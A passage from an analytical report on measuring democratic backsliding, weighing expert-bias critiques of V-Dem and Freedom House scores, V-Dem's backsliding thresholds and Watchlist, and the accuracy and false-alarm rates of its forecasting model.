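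V-Dem's labels followed a similar course, though they are harder to date. According to Business Recorder's coverage of V-Dem's second annual report, *Democracy for All?* (Lührmann, Dahlum and colleagues, 2018), published in May 2018, Hungary was one of four EU members that had dropped from liberal to electoral democracy over the previous decade. The 2018 data may place the downgrade in a much earlier year, but V-Dem had published no annual report before 2017 in which people could have read about it. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2020* (2020) then classified Hungary as no longer a democracy, almost ten years after parliament had curtailed the Constitutional Court's powers. V-Dem's separate list of backsliding countries can add a further delay, because a decline must pass a minimum size before it counts.

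Labels can change quickly when a score falls steeply, but they change slowly during gradual erosion of the kind Hungary's later scores record. Freedom House's *Freedom of the Press 2012* moved Hungary from Free to Partly Free for events in 2011, with a score of 36 on a scale where higher is worse. The Hungarian government called the report "utterly groundless" and "extremely biased", and its statement, *Govt communications state secy calls Freedom House report about Hungary groundless, biased*, mentions a decline of 13 points within two years. The score had therefore been about 23 two years earlier, and a fall that large quickly took Hungary across the cut-off. The United States also lost its liberal-democracy label quickly, in V-Dem's first report on President Trump's second term.

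## Whether expert scores are biased

Governments with low scores have a reason to call an index biased, as Hungary's did in 2012. In 2024, *PS: Political Science & Politics* published a symposium on a more careful version of the charge. In the opening article, *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng argued that expert coders may have grown more pessimistic while democracy worldwide stayed much the same. If they are right, part of the decline the indices show never happened, and a monitor of correction capacity that relies on expert scores will raise false alarms.

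### Incumbents still lose elections

Little and Meng reason that leaders undermine democracy mostly to stay in power. Banning opposition parties, controlling the media and filling election commissions with loyalists should all help them win elections. If backsliding were spreading, incumbents should be losing less often, which anyone can check without much expert judgment.

They collected observable indicators from several datasets, most of them covering 1980 to 2020:

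| Indicator | What Little and Meng found |
|---|---|
| How often the incumbent's party loses | Rose until about 2000, with no clear trend since |
| Winners' share of votes and seats | Generally declined |
| Whether several parties can compete, from 0 to 1 | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stayed level |
| Countries where the executive controls every lawmaking house | Over 70 percent before the 1990s; about 55 percent around 2010, after a slight rise |
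| Attempts to evade term limits, 2000 to 2018 | 60 serious attempts in 234 cases, 34 of them successful, with no clear trend |
| Constitutional limits on leaders | More common after the Cold War, then level or slightly rising |
| Journalists jailed and murdered | Jailings rose from about 2000; murders fell from about 2008 |

They also averaged twelve measures into one index, which left out the attacks on journalists. This index kept rising slowly after 2000, while V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) and Freedom House's scores fell modestly.

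Little and Meng accept that some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have become less democratic. They claim only that the evidence for a worldwide decline is too weak to justify the alarm about it.

To explain the gap between the two kinds of measure, they model the effect of a bias that all experts share:

change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

A constant bias cancels out when scores are compared over time, so experts who have always been too harsh still record the right trend. Their scores show a false decline only if they become harsher. V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for strict and lenient experts, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time.

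Suppose officials in a country harass forty reporters every year. In 2005 an expert hears of ten cases. By 2015 she hears of twenty because of phones and social media, and she lowers her rating although the harassment hasn't increased. Little and Meng also suggest that experts worried about the United States may look for similar trouble in the countries they rate. They show that news and academic writing about backsliding rose steeply, and faster than the expert scores fell.

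Another explanation they consider is that leaders have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in election data. They doubt this can explain the whole gap, because subtle methods that worked would still lead incumbents to win more often.

### What election results leave out

*Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, a reply by Freedom House's research director, Gorokhovskaia, points out that attacks on civil liberties, rather than on elections, drove the seventeen years of global decline that Freedom House had recorded by then. Its average scores for the electoral process hardly changed after 2005, and rose a little between 2006 and 2015, while its scores for expression, association and the rule of law fell.

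Much of the disagreement disappears when only elections are compared. This pattern is also evidence against general pessimism among raters, because such pessimism should have lowered the election scores too.

Gorokhovskaia adds that attacks on rights do damage even when the leader behind them loses an election, as Jair Bolsonaro did in Brazil in 2022. This argument is stronger when the aim is to measure correction capacity. In the pension case, the election was the last remedy, and it came eighteen months after the court's ruling. If the government had closed the newspaper and left the ombudsman's post vacant, it might still have lost the election because of high prices, but the new majority might never have heard of the stoppages.

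Hungary does not fully support either side. Orbán's defeat in April 2026 fits Little and Meng's view that voters can still remove leaders who weaken democratic institutions. But his government had begun to curb the courts and the press sixteen years earlier, and election results in between did not reflect this.

*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, by Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues from the V-Dem project, also finds that two thirds of the twelve-part index's components are poorly scaled, mostly because a country reaches the top score too easily. On one seven-step scale of competition for the legislature, the first five steps all describe countries where the opposition holds no seats. A government could do a great deal of harm without lowering its score on such a scale.

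Little and Meng's index can give absurd results for single countries. China scored a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, because only four components had data for China and all four were easy to satisfy. Its score fell to 0.75 in 2018, when it removed presidential term limits. Turkey's highest score, 0.95, was for 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng say their index summarises global trends and should not replace existing indices for individual countries. This only partly resolves the problem, because the global average includes China's 1.00.

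Data are also missing for many countries. In 43 percent of country-years, at least a quarter of the components have no value. Knutsen and colleagues find that gaps are more common where the EDI is falling, so the average tends to leave out countries in decline. This test is partly circular because it uses the disputed expert scores to decide which countries are declining. It would be more convincing if an independent source, such as a record of arrests and closures, showed the same pattern.

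### Reproducible measures can still be wrong

Little and Meng call an indicator objective if qualified people with the same information would reach the same answer. Even by that definition, objective indicators differ from expert ratings only in degree. Knutsen and colleagues report that when two coders worked on the same cases for the main election dataset, they agreed 83 percent of the time on average, but only 58 percent of the time on the hardest question.

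Agreement between coders is also weak evidence that a measure is valid. Knutsen and colleagues imagine an index that counts a country as democratic if its official name contains the word "democratic". Every coder would give the same answers, but the index would count North Korea as a democracy.

In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Sharon Crasnow (2025) distinguishes three aspects of objectivity and proposes a different understanding of the term, coherence objectivity. She argues that this understanding suits concepts such as democracy better than the one implicit in Little and Meng's article.

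One way to judge a measure's coherence is to ask whether it fits the definition of the concept, the country's known history and other evidence. Turkey's score of 0.95 in the year of a coup fails that test, even if another coder could easily reproduce it. But a mistake can pass the test when several indices share it because their experts read the same news, so observable indicators are still useful as a check, even a crude one.

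### Indirect tests for pessimism

V-Dem's defenders had to show that its experts' standards have not drifted, but they cannot test this directly because nobody knows the true scores. Knutsen and colleagues instead looked for patterns that growing pessimism among the experts should produce in the data.

Between 2012 and 2022, the EDI fell significantly in 32 countries, rose significantly in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. If a shared mood among experts had lowered the scores, most countries' scores should have fallen together. Scores for censorship and the repression of civil society were among the most likely to fall, while those for vote buying and the capacity of election authorities were among the least likely. Yearly changes have also not become more similar across countries.

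These results count against the simplest version of Little and Meng's model, in which bias lowers every score by the same amount. They count less against a bias that is strongest where news coverage is most negative, which could arise because experts on Hungary or India read far more about backsliding than experts on Uruguay.

Knutsen and colleagues also examined how V-Dem's experts revise their past ratings. An expert who had become more pessimistic might decide that her earlier scores were too generous and lower them. From 2019 onwards, fewer than 1.4 percent of experts revised their past scores on any of the 23 indicators behind the EDI, and the revisions did not tend to be downward. But an expert can become stricter without revising past scores, so this is weak evidence that standards have stayed the same.

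Knutsen and colleagues concede that the statistical model probably could not correct for all the experts on a country becoming stricter at once. V-Dem's steering committee says that a considerable decline in a score typically means that several experts have independently judged that conditions have worsened (V-Dem). Such agreement protects against one eccentric rater, but not against a change of mood that affects all the experts.

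### The experiment with V-Dem's own experts

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) later surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those eligible, for *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (V-Dem Working Paper 154). The experts gave their impressions of the past decade on a five-step scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), with 0.5 meaning no change.

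About 88 percent of the experts thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68 percent expected it to decline over the next. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country. But this correlation doesn't show which view caused the other, since an expert who sees democracy decline at home may assume that it is declining elsewhere too.

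To separate the two, Marquardt and colleagues randomised the order of the questions. About half of the experts answered the question about global democracy first, so they had the gloomy world picture in mind when they judged their own country. The others judged their own country first. If global pessimism makes experts judge their own countries more harshly, the first group should have been more negative.

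The survey also included a question on whether restaurants in the expert's country had improved, to test whether pessimism about politics would spread to an unrelated subject.

| Question about the expert's own country | Country questions first | Global question first | Difference (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Trend in restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

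The difference for democracy is too small to distinguish from chance, but the one for restaurants is statistically significant, so thinking about the state of the world made the experts more pessimistic about restaurants. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can separate global trends from the subject they know best.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the effects on the two questions did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore can't show that experts are less swayed by gloom when they judge democracy than when they judge restaurants. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. The study had a 34 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05 on the democracy question, and an 87 percent chance of detecting one of 0.10.

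The treatment was also mild. It reminded experts of something nearly all of them already believed, and years of reading about backsliding could influence them far more than the order of two questions. Anne Meng raised this concern with the researchers. The experiment makes a large, immediate effect unlikely, but it does not rule out a slow drift in standards.

Marquardt and colleagues then compared the survey answers with the same experts' V-Dem ratings. Experts' views of their own country predicted changes in their ratings better than their views of the world did, which suggests that experts rely more on local knowledge. For the indicators in the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), the change in ratings since 2012 differed by 0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1, between experts with the most pessimistic and the most optimistic views of global trends.

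A bias that is small on the full rating scale could still account for much of a small global trend. Marquardt and colleagues describe the link between experts' views of global trends and their ratings as small, which it is on the full scale, but the average change in those ratings was only −0.03. The experts' average view of global trends was 0.18, where 0.5 is neutral. If the link were entirely causal, neutral experts would have given ratings about 0.03 higher (0.32 × 0.09), which would cancel the average decline. The link is probably not entirely causal, since the experiment's result was weak.

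A bias of this size could not explain the largest declines in individual countries. If pessimism had lowered every expert-rated component of the American LDI by 0.03, the index would have fallen by about 0.06 under V-Dem's formulas, but it fell by 0.18 between 2024 and 2025. The survey's estimate also covers a change in ratings over roughly a decade, and if experts worldwide had suddenly become more pessimistic in 2025, many other countries' scores would have fallen too. Little and Meng's objection therefore applies less to a claim that one country is declining than to a claim about the whole world.

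### Predicting expert scores from observable facts

Another paper in the symposium, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, used observable indicators to predict expert scores rather than as an index of democracy. Its computer model used 26 indicators, such as parties' shares of seats and whether power had changed hands. The researchers trained the model only on years before 2000, when few people were writing about backsliding, then compared its predictions for later years with the published scores.

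The model thus applies twentieth-century standards to the twenty-first century. If the published scores fell only because raters became gloomier, the predictions should not fall. The table gives the global averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Polity is an older academic index whose data end in 2018.

| Index | Published peak and latest score | Predicted peak and 2022 score |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's EDI | 0.531 (2012), 0.494 (2022) | 0.553 (2017), 0.542 |
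| Polity | 0.710 (2015), 0.705 (2018) | 0.710 (2016), 0.688 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 (2005), 0.526 (2022) | 0.652 (2017), 0.641 |

All three sets of predictions fall slightly after 2016 or 2017, so some decline appears even without recent expert judgment. For V-Dem, the predicted score falls 0.011 from its peak, while the published score falls 0.037. Weitzel and colleagues warn against reading much into that gap, because nearly all of the EDI's values lie within the model's margin of error. They suggest that the headline should be "stasis, rather than backsliding".

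Freedom House's scores perform much worse. Their published average began to fall in 2006, while the predicted average kept rising for another eleven years. Weitzel and colleagues think the cause may be a change in method around the 2006 edition, when Freedom House reworded several questions and its coding guidelines and increased the number of analysts from 14 to 23. They conclude that the scores are probably not reliable for measuring change over time.

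Gorokhovskaia's reply offers only a partial defence. She explains that to lower a score, analysts need a real event or the culmination of a gradual change, with evidence of its effects, rather than just an impression. She adds that 72 percent of the analysts in 2022 were based outside the United States. These points answer the suggestion that American anxieties drive the scores. But the evidence rule won't prevent a false decline if analysts hear of more abuses than they used to and so can document more of them.

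The model can also be biased, because it relies on observable facts being as good a guide to the rest of a political system as they were before 2000. It would predict too high a score for a government that has since learned to run orderly elections while its allies buy newspapers. V-Dem's experts rated several countries, including Hungary, India and Turkey, well below the model's predictions. Those gaps could come from experts being too pessimistic, or from the kind of erosion that experts are there to detect.

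Weitzel and colleagues reply that serious media control should affect election results, and that if it doesn't, voters may have found news elsewhere. Hungary's 2026 election somewhat supports this, since the opposition won despite the government's hold on the media. But the missing local coverage reduced correction capacity regardless of who won.

### When a recent event dominates a rating

Experts may also give too much weight to recent events. Suppose a president suspends parliament in late November, about a month before V-Dem's reference date, and a court restores it ten days later. An expert who answers a few weeks afterwards might rate the legislature lower because the president suspended it so easily, or the court higher because it acted. Either rating could reflect the brief crisis more than the eleven ordinary months before it.

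*Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-national Indicators* (2024), by the political scientist Nils Weidmann, is among the works that Marquardt and colleagues cite as raising concerns about expert bias. Knutsen and colleagues say that the effect of rating events while they are still unfolding is difficult to assess directly. They found that experts disagree more about recent years when the question is broad, such as whether an election was free and fair, but they found no systematic disagreement on the specific question of whether any party boycotted the election.

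V-Dem's uncertainty interval reflects disagreement among experts, but not an overreaction they share. Experts rarely revise their ratings, so a first impression formed during a crisis may stay in the data for years.

Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to also rate selected dates as far back as 1900. An expert who has just considered a country's years of military rule is less likely to treat a bad month as the worst in its history. Specific questions help too, because experts can judge more calmly whether a government obeyed a particular kind of ruling than whether democracy is in danger. Such questions are also more useful for monitoring correction capacity.

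### Allies, party loyalties and donors

Political affinity is a separate problem from pessimism. A rater may be kinder to governments that share her values or are friendly with her own country. Freedom House has faced this suspicion for decades because it is an American organisation that rates America's allies and rivals. According to Weitzel and colleagues, Raymond Gastil did all its coding alone for many years, so his sympathies could have influenced every score.

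The usual test for bias compares an organisation's scores with those of other indices. Nils Steiner (2016) used this approach to study whether Freedom House rates United States allies as more democratic. Freedom House scores that exceed the others mainly for allies would suggest favouritism but wouldn't prove it. The other indices may underrate those countries, or may share the same bias.

For an early warning, favouritism matters most when it changes. Suppose a rater scores every US ally five points too high. If an ally loses ten points' worth of freedom, its score still falls by ten, so the trend is right even though the level is wrong. But if a country becomes an ally in the same year that it loses that freedom, its score falls by only five. And if an ally breaks with Washington but changes nothing at home, its score still falls by five.

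Knutsen and colleagues tested V-Dem's experts for ideological bias in their corruption ratings. They report that experts strongly committed to liberal democracy were no more likely than others to rate liberal countries as free of corruption, and that supporters of free markets did not rate free-market economies more favorably. The test covered only corruption, which is narrower than the state of a country's democracy.

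Party loyalty is a more pressing concern for the American scores, because it could affect one country's ratings without a worldwide change of mood. The best evidence comes from Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys political scientists at American universities and a sample of the public. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) used its data to look for signs of alarmism. Most of these researchers belong to Bright Line Watch, and they acknowledge that they might be contributing to any alarmism themselves.

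They found little sign that the most engaged experts are the gloomiest:

- Political scientists who answered the survey often were no more pessimistic than those who answered once or twice.
- Those who posted about democracy on Twitter at least weekly gave the United States 66 points out of 100, compared with 65 from those who did not use Twitter.
- Those whom V-Dem had invited to rate countries gave higher scores than the others did for 12 of 13 countries.
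- Experts rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did, and the gap was at its widest in the summer of 2023.

Experts agreed with Democrats far more than with Republicans. Across 30 features of American democracy, the correlation between experts' and Democrats' assessments stayed around 0.80. The correlation with Republicans' assessments fell sharply from late 2019 and again after the 2020 election, then partly recovered. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues suggest this may be because most academics lean towards the Democrats or because Democrats judged these matters more accurately.

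The experts' judgments varied widely by topic. In 2023 only 9 percent thought that the boundaries of electoral districts were unbiased, but 90 percent thought that government statistics were free of political influence. V-Dem's ratings for 2025 also varied, falling steeply for the legislature and mildly for the courts. People who were merely expressing dislike of a president would probably have given more uniformly negative judgments.

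Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues note that their surveys began only in 2017, when any bias may already have set in. They also had too few V-Dem coders who had rated their own country of expertise to compare with other political scientists. Comparing political scientists with one another would not show whether the whole discipline had become too pessimistic.

Funding could also bias the scores. Freedom House's donors in 2026 include Google and Meta, two large developers of AI. A donation is not evidence that a donor influenced a score, and most of Freedom House's 25 indicators concern the conduct of governments. The conflict of interest would be more serious if people used the scores to judge whether AI companies were weakening the press or their own regulators.

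### Which biases hide erosion and which invent it

The table sorts these biases by their likely effect on a country's score. The sorting is based on how each bias works, and the size of most of the biases is unknown.

| Bias | Likely effect | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Raters become more pessimistic or stricter | Invents or exaggerates erosion | Global averages, broad questions |
| Raters hear of a larger share of abuses | Invents erosion | Countries with growing media coverage |
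| Raters wait for proof of a law's effects | Hides erosion until late | Freedom House |
| Observable scales reach the top too easily | Hides erosion | Countries that still hold competitive elections |
| Data are missing for declining countries | Hides erosion | Global averages of observable indicators |
| Governments learn to avoid what an index counts | Hides erosion | Election results, counts of attacks |
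| Raters favour friendly governments | Hides erosion among friends, may exaggerate it among rivals | Countries whose alliances or ruling parties change |
| Raters focus on the latest crisis | Either | The most recent year |

Observable indicators are more likely than expert ratings to miss erosion, and less likely to show it where there is none. A fall in both is therefore strong evidence of a real decline. If only the expert scores fall, it helps to check which questions they fell on. A drop confined to censorship and judicial independence suggests real erosion by a government that doesn't interfere with elections, while an equal drop on every question suggests a change in the experts' mood.

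Polity may have exaggerated the decline of democracy in the United States. According to Little and Meng, it lowered the country's score from 10 to 8 after the 2016 election, lower than its score for the years when Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. By 2020 the score was 5, the same as Haiti's. Anyone relying on Polity alone would have had good reason to doubt warnings about American democracy.

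### The dispute inside V-Dem

The people who run V-Dem also disagree about how much its data show. The *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord and colleagues) comes from a team led by Staffan Lindberg at the V-Dem Institute. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions overstated. They object in particular to weighting countries by population and to counting how many countries fall into each category. These objections concern how the report summarises the scores, so they would apply even if every expert were unbiased.

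Weighting by population is a reasonable way to describe the experience of the average person rather than the average country, but it lets a few large countries determine the result. India has about 17.7 percent of the world's people, according to Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues. If its score falls by 0.20, the weighted world average falls by about 0.035. A plain average of 179 countries would fall by only about 0.001.

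Weighting by population also magnifies any error in India's score. If a few experts score India too harshly, the world as a whole can appear to have declined. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues note that V-Dem's more dire claims in recent years have relied on this weighting, which lets declines in a few large countries outweigh improvements in small ones. Little and Meng found that the weighted decline in expert scores was somewhat smaller when they left out India and China.

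Category counts have the same weakness as the labels they add up. A tiny drop in a country's score changes the count if it crosses the line between democracy and autocracy, while a fall from 0.45 to 0.15 may not. Democracy Without Borders, which covered the 2026 report, gives V-Dem's count as 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, compared with 91 and 88 a year earlier. A single expert's revised rating could cause a net change of one country.

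Combining the two methods produces the most dramatic figures. The report estimates that 74 percent of the world's people live in autocracies, including India's population. If V-Dem's experts had placed India just above the line, the figure would have been about 56 percent, even though life in India and everywhere else would have been the same.

The report's claim that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were backsliding in 2025 is easier to reconcile with the principal investigators' caution. According to the commentary, 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change that year, but V-Dem counts a country as backsliding based on a decline over several years. A slow decline can be real without producing a significant drop in any single year. Knutsen and colleagues found the same contrast in earlier data, with few clear changes over one year and many more over ten.

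## Alarm thresholds and forecasting models

V-Dem's figure of 44 backsliding countries depends on a rule that uses a continuous score to classify each country as backsliding or not. Any such rule measures how far the score has fallen from some starting point and flags the country if the fall exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays warnings.

### V-Dem's episode rule

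Since 2024, V-Dem's annual report has used a method called Episodes of Regime Transformation, which works with the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI). In the outline that Nord and colleagues give, the rule for a declining country works like this:

1. A possible episode begins when the EDI falls by more than 0.01 in a year.
2. V-Dem adds up the changes over the following years.
3. If the total loss passes 0.1, V-Dem lists the country as backsliding and back-dates the episode to the year when the decline began.
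4. If the total stays smaller, V-Dem treats the changes as fluctuations that measurement error could explain.
5. The episode ends when the score recovers or levels off.

Two lower thresholds serve as early warnings. A country whose score has fallen by at least 0.05 is a "near miss", and one whose score has fallen by at least 0.075 goes on a Watchlist. V-Dem treats declines smaller than 0.05 as noise.

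Suppose a country with an EDI of 0.80 loses 0.02 every year:

| Year | EDI | Total loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.02 | Noise |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.04 | Noise |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.06 | Near miss |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.08 | Watchlist |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Backsliding |

The country takes five years to reach the threshold, or six if the loss must be strictly more than 0.1. If the decline began in January 2021, V-Dem would list the country in March 2026 at the earliest, when it published the fifth year's scores. Because V-Dem back-dates the episode, anyone who looked the country up later would find that it began in 2021, as if V-Dem had given the warning then.

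In an extreme case, V-Dem first listed Croatia in 2026 for a decline that, by its current data, began in 2013. The rule could miss a slower decline entirely. A country that lost 0.009 a year would never start an episode under the rule as outlined here, even after twenty years and a total loss of 0.18.

Before 2024, V-Dem compared the latest score with the one from ten years earlier. That method misses the decline in a country that climbs from 0.50 to 0.65 in five years and falls back to 0.50 in the next five, because the two scores are the same. The episode rule would catch the fall of 0.15. But V-Dem has to decide where each episode starts and ends, and four of its principal investigators call those points "in many respects arbitrary". They prefer to compare all countries over the same period.

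### How much warning the Watchlist gave

V-Dem's 2026 report listed ten new backsliding countries. Four of them (Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia and Togo) had been on the 2025 Watchlist, and two (Croatia and Italy) had been near misses. Nord and colleagues report no such warning for the other four: Cambodia, Kuwait, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The Watchlist thus included 40 percent of the new cases. Its rate of false alarms is harder to establish. Cyprus, Namibia and Russia were also on the 2025 Watchlist and still had not crossed the threshold a year later, so at most four of seven warnings came true within the year. This is a respectable result, but the test is easy because a country on the Watchlist has already undergone three quarters of the decline needed to cross the threshold and needs to fall only a further 0.025.

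The four missed cases are more informative. The American decline came too fast for an intermediate warning. Kuwait's Emir suspended parliament indefinitely in 2024, yet the report published the following March apparently did not list the country even as a near miss. Cambodia is puzzling, because Nord and colleagues attribute its listing to marginal yearly losses over a decade. One more marginal loss could not have raised its total loss from below 0.05 to above 0.1, so probably either V-Dem had revised earlier scores or its small changes to the method that year had an effect.

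Lowering the threshold would bring earlier warnings but many more of them. In the 2026 report, the scores of 24 countries had fallen by between 0.05 and 0.1, including the eight on the Watchlist. With a threshold of 0.05, V-Dem would have listed 68 of 179 countries instead of 44. Nord and colleagues defend the high threshold as protection against false alarms. They think the count for 2025 may still rise as further declines push more countries past the threshold.

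### Countries that leave the list

A rule that is slow to raise an alarm can also be slow to withdraw it. V-Dem's 2025 report listed South Korea as a backsliding country. A year later, V-Dem placed it on the Watchlist of potential democratizers, which requires a gain of at least 0.075. V-Dem now dates the end of South Korea's decline to 2023, the year before the martial law crisis, so the 2025 listing apparently reflected an earlier decline. A reader who took the listing to mean that South Korea was still getting worse in early 2025 would have been wrong.

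Sierra Leone and Sudan left the list only because they were marginally below the threshold in the 2026 report, after hovering around it for several years. A country whose total loss is 0.102 in one edition and 0.098 in the next drops off the list, although nobody living there would notice the difference. One remedy is to set separate thresholds for entering and leaving, for example by listing a country at 0.1 and removing it only below 0.075. V-Dem does something close to this by keeping both countries on the Watchlist.

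Countries often leave the list without improving. Eleven left in 2026, and Nord and colleagues count only four as good news: Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea. Bangladesh left because its score had been stable for several years after 2021. Its score then fell again in 2025, and the same report moved it into the lowest category, closed autocracy. Russia and Turkey left earlier, after their governments had established stable autocratic rule. The list records countries whose scores are falling, so it can omit a country that has already lost most of its correction capacity.

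### An alarm that leaves out courts and legislatures

A more serious limitation of the rule for monitoring correction capacity is that the EDI leaves out legislative and judicial constraints on the government. A government could pack the courts and dismiss every watchdog, yet stay off V-Dem's list indefinitely if it left newspapers, parties and elections alone.

The steep fall in legislative constraints in the United States in 2025 contributed nothing to the country's listing. If freedom of expression had stayed at its 2024 level, the EDI for 2025 would have been about 0.83 instead of 0.74, and the country would almost certainly have stayed off the list.

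Applying the same rule to the horizontal and diagonal accountability indices would close this gap. V-Dem would have to set new thresholds for them, because a fall of 0.1 may be more unusual on one index than on another.

### V-Dem's forecasting model

The episode rule identifies declines that have already happened, while a forecasting model estimates the risk of future ones. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* predicts adverse regime transitions, in which a country drops at least one step in V-Dem's four categories: liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy and closed autocracy. The United States underwent such a transition in 2025.

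The model estimates each of 169 countries' probability of a transition within the next two years. It uses more than 400 variables, including V-Dem's own scores and data on income, population, ethnic groups' access to power, coups and armed conflict. V-Dem trained it on more than 7,000 country-years since 1970.

The forecast is the plain average of three models:

- A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability, with a penalty that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables.
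- A random forest averages many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data.
- A gradient-boosted forest builds its trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

Averaging the three models' forecasts helps because their errors tend to differ, but it also makes it hard for V-Dem to tell which variables produced a given forecast. A reader who saw a high risk for Peru, for example, would not know whether to worry about its courts or its newspapers.

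To test the model, V-Dem trained it on data up to 2009, used the 2010 data to forecast 2011 and 2012, then added a year and repeated the process. This kept future outcomes out of the training data. But V-Dem used version 12 of its dataset, released in 2022, for every round, so the 2010 scores included later revisions. The published accuracy may therefore be somewhat higher than the model would achieve in real time.

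One of V-Dem's two measures of accuracy for 2010 to 2019 is the area under the ROC curve, which was 0.85, compared with 0.50 for guessing. This means that a randomly chosen case that ended in a transition had an 85% chance of having received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case that did not.

The second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.45. Precision is the share of alarms that prove correct, and recall is the share of transitions flagged by an alarm. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.04, because about 4 percent of cases end in a transition.

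### Why most alarms can be false

The same model can receive both scores, one excellent and one mediocre, as an invented example shows. With 169 countries and a base rate of 4 percent, about seven countries will have a transition and 162 will not. Suppose a model ranks all 169 by risk, and the seven rank 1st, 2nd, 6th, 13th, 29th, 60th and 87th.

Pairing each of the seven countries that declined with each of the other 162 gives 1,134 pairs. The country that declined has the higher rank in 964 of them (85 percent), so the area under the ROC curve is 0.85. Precision is 1/1 at the first of the seven, 2/2 at the second, 3/6 at the third, and so on down to 7/87 at the last. These seven values average 0.45. The invented model therefore has the same two scores as V-Dem's.

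Whoever uses the model then has to decide how far down the ranking to raise an alarm:

| Countries flagged | Transitions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 3 of 7 | 3 | 50% |
| 13 | 4 of 7 | 9 | 69% |
| 29 | 5 of 7 | 24 | 83% |
| 60 | 6 of 7 | 54 | 90% |
| 87 | 7 of 7 | 80 | 92% |

To catch five of the seven declining countries, the user has to accept 24 false alarms. The model is still useful, since 29 countries picked at random would include only about one of the seven. But most of its alarms are false because the other 162 countries are stable, and even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the seven declining countries can.

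The base rate also varies from year to year, from about 1.4 to 10 percent for transitions according to V-Dem. If the model kept flagging five in seven of the declining countries and 24 in 162 of the stable ones, about one alarm in three would be correct in the year with the highest rate, but only about one in sixteen in the year with the lowest. People who judged the model by a few quiet years might therefore drop it shortly before transitions became more common.

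Some of these false alarms would be less mistaken than they look, because the model predicts changes in V-Dem's categories and so shares their weaknesses. If a country lost a great deal of press freedom but stayed in the same category, a forecast of a category change would count as wrong.

### Whether the model has kept its accuracy

V-Dem's test scores for the model, 0.85 and 0.45, cover years only up to 2019, so they describe how it did in the 2010s. The latest forecast on the project's page covers 2022 and 2023. It could be checked simply by comparing its risk estimates with the categories V-Dem has since assigned, but the page has no such comparison.

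The closest thing to a later test is a student project with similar data. Warode, Winkler and Wirth (2022), in *Data for Democracy*, trained two models on the years up to 2015 and tested them on 2016 to 2020. Their data had 335 transitions and nearly 7,700 country-years without one, again a base rate of about 4 percent. The two models did about equally well in validation, but one did significantly better on the test years, so the validation results were a poor guide to which model would do better on new years.

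*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn 2019), the working paper behind V-Dem's model, states that no public system for forecasting these transitions had existed before. V-Dem then built a second tool, the Democratic Space Barometer, which would be better suited to measuring correction capacity. According to the overview of V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, the Barometer separately forecasts sharp improvements and sharp declines in six areas, including information, association and government. A warning about information would concern a society's ability to detect harms, and one about association would concern people's ability to contest them. However, the Barometer's forecasts cover only 2020 and 2021.

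Newer projects aim for faster forecasts. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* describes models that forecast regime breakdown month by month. The Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes using newspaper text to predict events such as coups and attacks on judicial independence.

### Early signs in countries that later declined

A monitor could also do without a large model if one or two institutions reliably weakened before the rest. A comparison in Stanford Social Innovation Review looked for such signs in 2013 data. It took countries that Freedom House had rated Free in 2013 and compared those that had become Partly Free by 2024 with those that had not. It did the same for Partly Free countries that became Not Free. For each group it used V-Dem's data to score five conditions:

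| Condition in 2013 | Free countries | Partly Free countries |
|---|---|---|
| Economic opportunity | Strongest sign of later decline | Not among the main signs |
| Rule of law | Lower where decline followed | Lower where decline followed |
| Open debate | Lower where decline followed | Lower where decline followed |
| Civil society | Weaker sign than economic opportunity | Lower where decline followed |
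| Elections | Moderate sign | No useful sign |

The weak result for elections fits the earlier evidence that governments often damage other institutions first. The results for the rule of law and open debate matter most for correction capacity because they held in both groups.

However, the comparison is too simple to serve as an alarm. Only 23 countries became less free over the period, and the comparison shows only correlation. A low score may also reflect where a country started. A Free country with weak courts is probably already close to the Partly Free line, so a smaller decline would take it across. The comparison also checked the signs against the same countries it used to find them, without testing them on later years.

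The article names the United States, Brazil and Chile as Free countries with low economic opportunity. V-Dem's 2026 report lists the United States as backsliding, Brazil as democratizing and Chile as neither. An alarm based on economic opportunity alone would so far have been false for two of these three countries, though one report can't settle a question about an eleven-year trend.

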